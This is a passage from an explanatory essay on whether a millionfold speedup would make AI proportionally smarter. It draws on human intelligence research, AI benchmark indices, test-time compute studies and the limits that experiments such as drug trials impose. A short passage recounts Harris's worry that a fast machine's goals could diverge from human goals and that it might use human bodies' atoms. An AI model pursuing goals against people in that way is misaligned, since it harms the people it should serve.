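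Schubert and Frischkorn cite another result against the idea that fast nerves simply lead to high intelligence. If fast brain responses raised intelligence by helping people take in evidence faster, the rate of taking in evidence should account for the link between fast responses and intelligence. In a direct test, it accounted for very little of that link. They think the link comes from how well the brain's networks are connected, which a drug can't easily change.

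### Why high scorers take longer over hard problems

The tasks in these studies of speed are all so easy that almost everyone gets them right. The results differ for problems that take real thought. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed results from 1,176 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping study. The participants took an untimed pattern-reasoning test of 24 questions, which started easy and became very hard.

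People with higher general intelligence were faster on the simple tests of speed, as usual. They also reached the right answer sooner on the first eight reasoning questions, but on the other 16 they took longer than lower-scoring people who got the same question right.

Schirner and colleagues considered whether high scorers took longer on average only because they saw more of the hard questions, since the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row. Comparing times question by question rules that out. Guessing could still account for some of the difference, because the test is multiple-choice, and when weaker participants get a very hard question right, they have more often guessed, which is quick. But guessing probably doesn't explain the steady shift from faster to slower as the questions get harder.

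The researchers also built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each one to a simulated decision-making circuit. The models of people with higher reasoning scores made fewer mistakes but took longer. The circuit gathered evidence for longer when the signals reaching it were more synchronised, and decided prematurely when they were less so. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in real brains is weak. The correlation between the participants' brain connectivity and their solution times was only 0.13.

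These results show that good reasoners have more than quickness. When a problem is hard, they keep working on it and delay their answer, and a fast machine that answered as soon as it could would lack that habit. Speed could still help, because the extra minute that a careful person spends on a hard question would take Harris's machine 60 millionths of a second, so it could be very careful and still answer quickly.

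### How far the human evidence applies to machines

People differ very little in speed compared with the factor of a million. In the 2017 study by Schubert and colleagues, the average time to respond to one of four possible signals was 477 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 83. Someone two standard deviations faster than average would take about 310 milliseconds, and someone two standard deviations slower would take about 640, so nearly everyone falls within about a factor of two. A million is about 20 doublings, so even if speed correlated perfectly with intelligence within the first doubling, we would learn almost nothing about the other 19.

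Speed could account for 35 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people without making up 35 per cent of intelligence itself. In a race between identical cars, the drivers account for nearly all the differences in lap times, but no driver could finish without an engine. Human brains are also built to much the same plan. Any part of intelligence that everyone shares contributes nothing to the differences between people, but a machine might lack it.

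Speed may also help people for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. What we hold in mind lasts only seconds, so someone who works quickly can use more of it before it fades. The review section of *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* mentions a similar idea, that faster people may be better at holding on to information. A computer's memory doesn't fade between steps, so a faster processor brings no such benefit. Even a perfect software copy of a brain wouldn't benefit in this way, because running all its processes a million times faster would also make it forget a million times faster.

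According to the same paper, timed and untimed versions of an intelligence test correlate well, but a time limit makes the score depend partly on speed. A machine a million times faster than people would therefore have a large advantage in a timed test, but in an untimed test its speed would help only if it did something useful with the extra steps.

AI systems let us separate speed from ability more cleanly than the nicotine trial did. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, speeds up a Claude model without making it more capable. Faster models aren't always more capable than slower ones, either. Mercury 2 writes about 15 times as many tokens a second as GPT-6 Astra but is less capable.

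### A general factor among AI models

AI models also show something like g. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as size increased.

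This factor may have a different origin from the human one. In a group of children aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A collection of AI models similarly mixes small and large models, and old and new ones. Companies try to make each new model better at everything, so scores on unrelated tests rise together. Many of the models are also modified copies of one another, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 people would.

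Epoch AI uses the pattern to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model gets a capability C, and each benchmark (a standard test for AI models) gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 160, for example, a model at 150 should score 27 per cent and a model at 174 should score 80 per cent. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, so it can compare models that have never taken the same test.

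In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady rise on a combined scale is good evidence that AI models are improving in general, not only on a few tests. But the index can't show that capability has a single dimension, because its formula assumes that it does.

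Epoch AI has found signs of others. In a 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for patterns that remained after removing general capability. The clearest one set Claude models apart. For their general level, they were strong at long tasks with tools and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The weakness in mathematics did not last, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

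Abilities can be far more uneven than that. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Eight months later the best AI systems still failed almost completely at the games of ARC-AGI-3, which ordinary people can work out for themselves. Hardly anyone who could win that medal would be baffled by the games. The gap then closed within six months, so a weakness in an AI system is poor evidence of a permanent limit. But while the weakness lasts, a single index number hides it, and the missing ability may be essential to a research project.

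### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks that ranking minds on one scale is a mistake. In the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly complains that people picture intelligence as something like loudness, rising along a line from a mouse to a chimpanzee, a person and finally a superintelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. (Kelly also argues that thinking can't replace experiments, which is a separate objection.)

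Pinker reaches a similar view from psychology. He describes intelligence as a set of devices, each containing knowledge about how to reach certain goals. People have devices for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. A computer may have some of these but not others, and may have some that people lack, such as one for simulating the climate. Pinker therefore rejects the idea that intelligence is a magic potion that solves any problem if the dose is large enough.

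The usual reply is that people also have many abilities, yet a general factor, g, still predicts how well they do at school and at work. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single score must be meaningless, but it doesn't fully answer Kelly. g comes from comparing people with each other, so we can't use it to determine whether squirrels, people and computers belong on the same scale.

A better reply needs no general factor. If one mind is better than another on every dimension, it is more intelligent however we weight the dimensions. The weights matter only when each mind is better at something. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning experiments, while system B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A scores higher on average, 65 to 62.5, but if planning counts double, B scores higher, 63.3 to 56.7. For research, we can also ignore dimensions that make no difference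 to it, such as skill at burying nuts.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is much weaker now than when he made it. The systems that improved fastest after 2017 were general ones, and Claude, which also writes code and answers letters, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Trade-offs exist at any given level of resources, but a system with far more resources can still be better at everything.

The objection is to claims about how intelligent a machine could be, so it mostly doesn't apply to the speed argument, which requires only a faster machine. But it does matter for real AI systems, because their strengths differ from ours and they therefore have no single speed advantage over people. A system might check a proof thousands of times faster than a mathematician but take longer than a child to work out the rules of a new game. Even if we knew its speed at every task, we could not combine those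 speeds into a single speedup for science without deciding how much each task contributes.

### Why "a million times smarter" has no meaning

Writers sometimes go from "a million times faster" to "a million times smarter". Kurzweil told the *Guardian* in 2024 that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Saying "a million times faster" makes sense because time has a true zero, but "a million times smarter" makes sense only if intelligence has one too.

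The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the relevant distinctions in 1946. Numbers can stand for more or less information about the things they measure, and this limits what we can do with them:

| Type of scale | What it tells us | Example | A meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Places in a race | She finished ahead of him |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | Today is 10 degrees warmer than yesterday |
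| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Time, length, weight | This took twice as long |

On an interval scale, ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. If one day is 20 °C and another is 10 °C, the first number is twice the second, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. Calling the first day "twice as warm" therefore doesn't state a fact about the weather.

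An IQ of 0 does not mean no intelligence, because 100 is only the number psychologists chose for the average. Someone with an IQ of 150 is therefore not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. A worse problem is that an IQ score only shows a person's place among other people. A score of 130, for example, is higher than about 98 per cent of people's scores. If scores followed an ideal bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and higher numbers would not correspond to any place in the human population. Taken literally, "a million times smarter" than an average person would mean an IQ of 100 million, which would not measure anything.

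The Capabilities Index was not designed for ratios either. When Epoch AI set up the scale in 2025, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, and lowered every other capability and difficulty score by 100, the formula would predict the same test results, because it uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. But Claude Fable 5.2 would have 74 points instead of 174. Its lead over GPT-5 would still be 24 points, but the ratio of their scores would rise from 1.16 to 1.48.

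We can get a meaningful ratio from the index by using the odds of success, which are the chance of getting a question right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about four, and a gain of 138 points multiplies them by about a million. But if one model got half the questions right, a second model with odds a million times better would get 99.9999 per cent right, which is only twice as many. A factor of a million in one quantity can therefore be a factor of two in another that seems to measure the same success.

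Harris avoids this mistake, because years of work have a true zero and can be multiplied. Anyone claiming a millionfold gain in science also needs a quantity of that kind to measure the results. The number of discoveries per year qualifies, but counting discoveries gives a minor lemma the same weight as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

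## What extra speed can and cannot buy

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours, but the dog would probably still not know any arithmetic.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human's but faster. Strong superhumanity would involve some deeper difference, which he found hard to specify. He also doubted that a fast mind could stay productive if its capacity never grew, and thought that after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". Harris's machine would reach that age on about its second day. Nobody has lived long enough to test this, and a machine that kept learning might avoid this problem.

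Harris's machine starts out as capable as a good research team, so the dog is not a counterexample to his argument. But some discoveries may be as far beyond such a team as arithmetic is beyond a dog. If so, the team would not make them in 20,000 years, or even in 20 million.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways in which a machine could surpass people, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

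- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

The summary compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. Harris's machine is a speed superintelligence, and the million ordinary research teams would be a collective one. As evidence that quality is separate, Bostrom compares people with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability.

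Bostrom also argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they would have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at. A fast mind could spend its first few centuries of thinking on how to build a better mind, and if it succeeded, its speed would have led to higher quality. This is a good answer to Vinge's doubts about fast human-level minds, since people already do AI research. It doesn't apply to a sped-up dog, which couldn't start that research.

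### Deutsch's case that quality is no separate barrier

Deutsch denies that any mind could have ideas that people are unable to grasp. His argument, as he gave it to Harris, has five steps:

1. All universal computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. Explanations are information, and to understand one is to process it.
4. So a person can understand any explanation that another mind can, unless the person lacks time, memory or knowledge.
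5. People can acquire knowledge, and they can add speed and memory with technology.

Deutsch argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that ordinary computing can do the work of any special hardware. He was answering the objection that some thoughts may need such hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, suggests that aliens might understand things beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch's example is a person born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could replace it.

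Harris suggested that an alien trying to explain everything to us might do no better than a physicist teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken's neurons are not much slower than ours, but that it lacks memory and the right knowledge, such as how to learn a language. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has enough memory, and that extremely fine surgery could in principle give it the knowledge to think like a person. Deutsch therefore agrees with Vinge that speeding up an animal would achieve little, but he thinks this is because the animal lacks the right software.

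Deutsch accepts that minds differ in quality, because he counts creativity as a kind of knowledge. In his essay "Creative Blocks", quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet*, he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. Human brains all run at roughly the same speed, so on his view nearly all of that difference comes from better software.

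### Whether differences between people are only software

In *David Deutsch*, Patel tested the argument against differences between people. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch said brain damage can limit what a person can learn, but it can't explain a group this large. He thinks most of these people grew up in a different intellectual culture and would have to learn much of ours first. He knows someone who would like to speak Mandarin and has no brain defect preventing it, but who will never want it enough to do the work. Some of his relatives were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

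Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, and that brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait that identical twins share and nobody has thought to measure. That is possible, but an unknown trait could explain almost any resemblance between twins, and Deutsch himself holds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. His better reply is that genes can supply software as well as hardware, so evidence that a difference is inherited doesn't show that it is permanent.

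The two also disagree about animals. A cat may climb onto a worktop and jump at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. Patel sees this as a guess followed by a test, and therefore as a limited form of creativity. If creativity can be limited in cats, it might be limited in people too. Deutsch attributes the jump to a sophisticated genetic program that would make another cat do the same in the same position. He also points out that no cat can tell a story. His account shows that the jump need not be creative, but it doesn't show that creativity must be all or nothing. Patel had argued in a 2022 essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, that Deutsch's theory can't explain why some animals are clever.

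People whose brains run at similar speeds differ enormously in how much science they produce, and for the speed argument it matters little whether the cause is genes or culture. Someone who can't add up a deposit slip would have plenty of time to learn in 20,000 years, but would also need books or teachers and a reason to start.

### Possible in principle and feasible in practice

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. With unlimited memory and time, all universal computers can run the same programs, but real computers have limited amounts of both, and some are much more capable than others. Deutsch acknowledges this limit. He told Patel that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the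 age of the universe to solve.

Suppose someone has the complete program of a mind better than any human's, and the program is the size of the language model in the Chinese room example. Like the clerk, they would need thousands of years to work out each word by hand. Even working a million times faster, they would need about 500 years to produce an 80,000-word book. Extra speed can therefore improve the quality of their work by this method, but the method is hopelessly slow.

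The person might also finish the book without understanding it, like the clerk in the room. This is a reason to doubt step 3 of Deutsch's argument, that to understand an explanation is to process it. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raises the same doubt, and adds that people would have no way of noticing if there were ideas they could not think of. By the same reasoning, Deutsch could not settle the question by replying that nobody has ever found such an idea, because we should expect that whether or not such ideas exist.

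### The 20,000-year teenagers

Deutsch also relied on step 5, that people can share in any gain in speed, when he answered Harris about the teenagers who scheme for 20,000 years in a week. He said that a difference in speed "has to be judged relative to the available hardware". The teenagers would start with our culture and values, so they could later move beyond our reach only if they had better hardware, which people could use too.

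Harris replied that the machine might come before the brain implant, because we might need a superintelligent machine to tell us how to connect our brains to it. By then its goals might already have diverged from ours. Deutsch accepted this for the sake of argument and said the machines' values would then be about as strange to us as those of our own descendants in 20,000 years, which might seem horrible to us without being wrong. Harris answered that we will never meet those descendants, whereas the machines would be here and might have other uses for the atoms in our bodies.

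How long people have to adapt depends on how quickly machines reach full speed. A machine at Deutsch's first stage does a year of thinking in a week, which is about 52 times human speed, and its speed would have to double a little over 14 times to reach a million times human speed. People would have about 14 years to adapt if speed doubled every year, but only about 14 weeks if it doubled every week.

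Slower machines did come first, as Deutsch expected, and GPT-6 Astra produces text at about 21 times the speed of speech. Machines are also ahead of brain implants so far, as Harris feared. Implants have mainly helped people with paralysis to communicate and control devices, and none makes a healthy person think 21 times faster.

Another reason to expect implants to stay behind is that a device speeds up only the part of thinking it takes over, whereas even a notebook can add memory. If a device did 90 per cent of someone's thinking instantly and neurons did the rest, the person would think at most ten times faster, by Amdahl's law. To keep up with a millionfold speedup, people would have to replace nearly all of the brain's processing.

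Deutsch might answer that people need only understand the machines' ideas, which is easier than coming up with them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis only partly tests this claim, because people can rely on the proof without fully understanding it.

### How far a factor of a million goes

How much a millionfold increase in speed helps with a problem depends on how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size *n*:

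| Growth of the work | Example | What a million times the speed allows |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Reading *n* pages | A million times as many pages |
| *n*² | Comparing every pair among *n* items | 1,000 times as many items |
| *n*³ | Checking every group of three among *n* items | 100 times as many items |
| 2^*n* | Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 20 more choices |

The last row follows because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, and 20 doublings multiply it by just over a million. Someone who can try every combination of 30 choices in a week could therefore handle about 50 choices in the same time at a million times the speed. The number of routes a travelling salesman could take grows even faster as cities are added. There are 181,440 possible round trips through ten cities. Someone with time to check all of those could check every round trip through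 15 cities at a million times the speed, but not 16.

Good ideas make exhaustive search unnecessary. In 1954 the mathematicians George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest route through 49 American cities, working largely by hand. They began with an easier problem that also allowed answers that weren't real routes, such as several separate loops. The shortest answer to the easier problem can't be longer than the shortest real route. They then added rules to exclude invalid answers until the shortest one left was a real route, which proved that no route could be shorter.

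The number of possible routes through 49 cities has 61 digits. A machine checking a trillion trillion routes every second would need more than ten billion billion times the age of the universe to check them all. Three people found the shortest route with a good method, and no plausible increase in speed would have let them find it without one. By 2006 other mathematicians had used computers and improved versions of the method to find the shortest route through 85,900 points.

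Speed can still help a mind find such methods. Harris's machine could spend ten years of its own time looking for a shortcut while only about five minutes passed for everyone else. This works if the shortcut exists and is the sort of idea the machine can have, but for many problems nobody knows whether there is one.

### How much AI models gain from thinking longer

A machine that runs a million times faster can generate a million times as many tokens before a deadline. So researchers can learn something about the value of speed by giving the same AI model more tokens to think with and measuring how much its results improve.

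On easy problems, extra thinking stops helping almost immediately. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment that capped a model's thinking at limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens, along with runs of up to 10,000. On two standard sets of mathematics problems, accuracy stopped improving at 256 tokens, the lowest limit. On harder competition problems, many runs never settled on an answer, whatever the limit.

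In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets, up to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task. The researchers were mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table compares results at the largest budget that other evaluators typically use with results at the new limit. The last column shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

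| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
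| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Performance on TerminalBench looks unresponsive to extra tokens only because the token budget rose so little, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The averages are rough because models differed greatly and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also lenient, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and its best one counted even if it later switched to another answer.

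AISI found a similar pattern on cybersecurity tasks, where each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. A millionfold increase in speed is only 20 doublings. At 1.9 points each, they would add 38 points on Humanity's Last Exam if the gains continued that far.

Part of the benefit came from telling the models which answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

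The benefit of longer thinking also depends on the type of question. *GIM* (2026), a study of tasks that combine several abilities, measured how much models improved at higher thinking settings. Performance on spatial problems rose by 0.42 on the study's ability scale from low to medium, but by only about 0.12 from medium to high. Performance on logical reasoning rose by 0.31 and then another 0.26. Performance on world knowledge, like that on spatial problems, rose little from medium to high, as one would expect, since thinking for longer can't help a model recall a fact it never learned.

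#### Repeated attempts

A fast machine can also retry a problem many times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, then one of the leading models, solved 29 per cent of 290 problems in a single try and 46 per cent at least once in 32 tries. The first doubling of tries added 5.4 percentage points but the fifth added only 1.5, so Epoch AI expected the total to stay below 50 per cent. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none of them.

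New information helped the models more than repeated attempts did. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other tested model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, probably because it was the only tested model that could search the web.

Epoch AI uses a simple model to show why 132 failed tries don't prove that a machine can't solve a problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the machine gets each one right half the time, it will succeed in one try out of 1,024 on average, and needs about 709 tries for an even chance of at least one success. With 20 steps, it needs about 727,000. So in this model, too, a million times the speed gets a machine through about 20 difficult steps. But a machine that got each step right nine times out of ten would solve the 20-step problem in about one try out of eight. It would need only a handful of tries instead of hundreds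 of thousands, and people would have far fewer wrong answers to sort through.

#### When longer thinking stops helping

More thinking can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns and is associated with models abandoning correct answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. However, the researchers designed those tasks to cause errors, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

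Other evidence for a ceiling is easy to overstate. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8 per cent of trivial puzzles but only 5.7 per cent of those that people find hard, although models used several times as many tokens on the hard ones. Harder puzzles both lower accuracy and lengthen the reasoning, so the extra tokens may still have helped. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which compares 19 models, concludes that extra computing can't help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it. But each model answered in a single pass, so the comparison doesn't rule out gains from other ways of using the time.

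Better models gain more from the same extra thinking time, and any ceiling on those gains is specific to the model. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The later models gained mostly by solving harder problems and succeeding more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

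*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the computing to train a model has to give it about 25 times as much thinking to get the same performance. That rate can't hold for very large increases in thinking, because performance levelled off in every generation of models, and models with more training scored higher with any amount of thinking. A millionfold increase in thinking would therefore make up for less than the roughly 19,000-fold cut in training that the rate implies.

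#### From longer thinking to longer tasks

For a claim about years of research, the length of the tasks a model can complete is a more useful measure than its test score. AISI estimates that when it raised the token limit for the best models from 2.5 million to 50 million, the cybersecurity tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time grew from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. The tasks became seven times as long with twenty times as many tokens. If the same relation held up to a millionfold increase in tokens, the tasks would become about 7,900 times as long, and Harris's machine would do about 150 years of work in a week instead of 19,200.

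Other data give a higher figure. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that problems that take people ten times as long need roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens. At that rate, the machine would do about 2,400 years of work in a week. The difference between 150 and 2,400 years shows how unreliable extending short trends this far is. Harris's machine would generate about two trillion tokens in its week, while the longest run that AISI mentions used one billion. In that run, a model tried to rebuild existing software from scratch and made progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

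## How far experiments limit the speed of discovery

Harris's machine could spend 20,000 years thinking about everything people already know, but most sciences also need new observations. Kevin Kelly raised this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay in The Technium on his own website. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough thought can solve any problem.

Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a huge machine that smashes particles together. Nobody could produce working fusion within a day just by reading about nuclear fission. Biology experiments may take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, but disputes the idea that a very intelligent machine would cure cancer or ageing soon after being switched on.

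Pinker thinks such people confuse AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one subject at a time, at the pace of events. Reading the whole internet would not make it all-knowing, because even a huge amount of data is finite.

Kelly's remark about colliders goes too far if it applies to physics in general. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the long axis of Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, so thinking produced new knowledge from a 56-year-old puzzle. But the theory also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to wait for the 1919 eclipse to check that.

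### Amdahl's law with a very fast thinker

Amdahl's law, which limits what a million parallel copies can do, also limits what one fast thinker can do. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and a machine does it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of time that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as time spent waiting for cells to grow. The term p/s is the thinking time that remains after the speedup. When s is a million, p/s is almost zero and the gain is close to 1/(1 − p), unless there is hardly any waiting.

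| Share of time spent thinking | Gain at 30 times human speed | Gain at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 30 | 500,000 |

In the last row, a project that takes people a year includes only 32 seconds of waiting, yet the machine still does half the work Harris predicts. At the other end of the table, it makes little difference whether the machine thinks 30 times faster than people or a million times faster. The exact speed matters only for work with very little waiting, such as pure mathematics.

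The formula assumes that thinking and experiments take turns. A biologist whose cells need a week to grow may do all the necessary thinking during that week, and then a faster thinker would save no time at all. The formula also takes the amount of waiting as fixed, which is unfair to the machine. If better thinking also shortened the rest of the project by a factor w, the gain would be:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p)/w + p/s)

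If p is 90 per cent and w is 10, a machine a million times faster would speed up the project 100 times instead of 10. The best replies to Kelly are about w.

### A drug from first research to launch

Developing a drug involves a lot of waiting. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of the business of developing cancer drugs, puts the typical time in the pharmaceutical industry at 13.5 years. Discovery takes 4.5 years, and preclinical testing, before any person takes the drug, takes one year. The three phases of human trials take 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years, and another 1.5 years pass between the application for approval and the launch.

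| Stages that become instant | Time left | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 9 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery and preclinical testing | 8 years | 1.7 |
| Everything except human trials | 6.5 years | 2.1 |

Even the 1.5-fold gain is generous, because chemists spend much of the discovery stage making and testing compounds. For the later stages, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (2026) cites one estimate of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval, and another of a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. On the longer estimate, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

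AI sped up some stages of one recent drug's development much more than others. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026), an Argentine news report, describes Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment that Chinese regulators have conditionally approved. Its developers screened about 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. AI cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. The team then spent two years improving the molecule it chose. Getting from identifying the candidate to finishing the trials took three and a half years, which is fast for the industry but far longer than the days AI took to narrow the list.

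These durations are for drugs that succeed, but most drugs fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures for the share of drugs that pass each phase of trials: about 70 per cent, 33 per cent and 25 to 30 per cent. Multiplying these rates implies that only 6 or 7 per cent of drugs pass all three. According to the review of cancer drugs, 56 per cent of failures in the second and third phases were because the drug didn't work well enough, and 28 per cent were because it wasn't safe. A thinker that could predict these failures might find a good drug at the first or second attempt instead of the fifteenth, but it would not shorten that drug's trials.

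### How much a single observation can teach

Yudkowsky thinks people learn far less from their observations than they could. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where people as clever as Einstein are common. The stars start to flicker in a code that turns out to be a picture, and the next picture arrives ten years later. People study the first picture so thoroughly that one of their theories already fits the second, and the third requires only a correction. The senders turn out to be aliens who live so slowly that three of their days last half a billion years on Earth. People therefore think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, and they use the time to outwit them. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us.

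Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replies that the video could not support even Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to assume an unseen object the size of the Earth. A force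 that simply pulls everything down would be a simpler guess.

More video would not help much. It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, and a fourth can test whether it is constant, but the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal also illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were made by graphics software with no law of gravitation in it.

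titotal has the better of this argument. A mathematician can write down the equations of general relativity without any data, but can't tell from an apple that they are true. Still, titotal accepts that an AI could have reached the known laws of physics far sooner than people did from the same experimental results. Better thinkers may therefore need fewer experiments, though they can't do without them.

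Choosing experiments well might greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test for contamination takes a week. Testing one sample at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. Mixing a little of half the samples together and testing the mixture rules out half of them in a single test. Repeating this with the remaining samples finds the contaminated one in ten weeks.

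An even better plan takes a single week. The experimenter gives each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Each mixture contains every sample with a one in that position. The experimenter then tests all ten mixtures at once, and each result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number.

Good planning shrinks the formula's 1 − p term by cutting the number of rounds, but it doesn't shorten each round. Finding the answer still takes at least a week unless the planner also comes up with a faster test. The puzzle is also easier than most research because the planner knows all the possible answers in advance. Scientists often have to design another round when a result surprises them.

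### Parallel, smaller and simulated experiments

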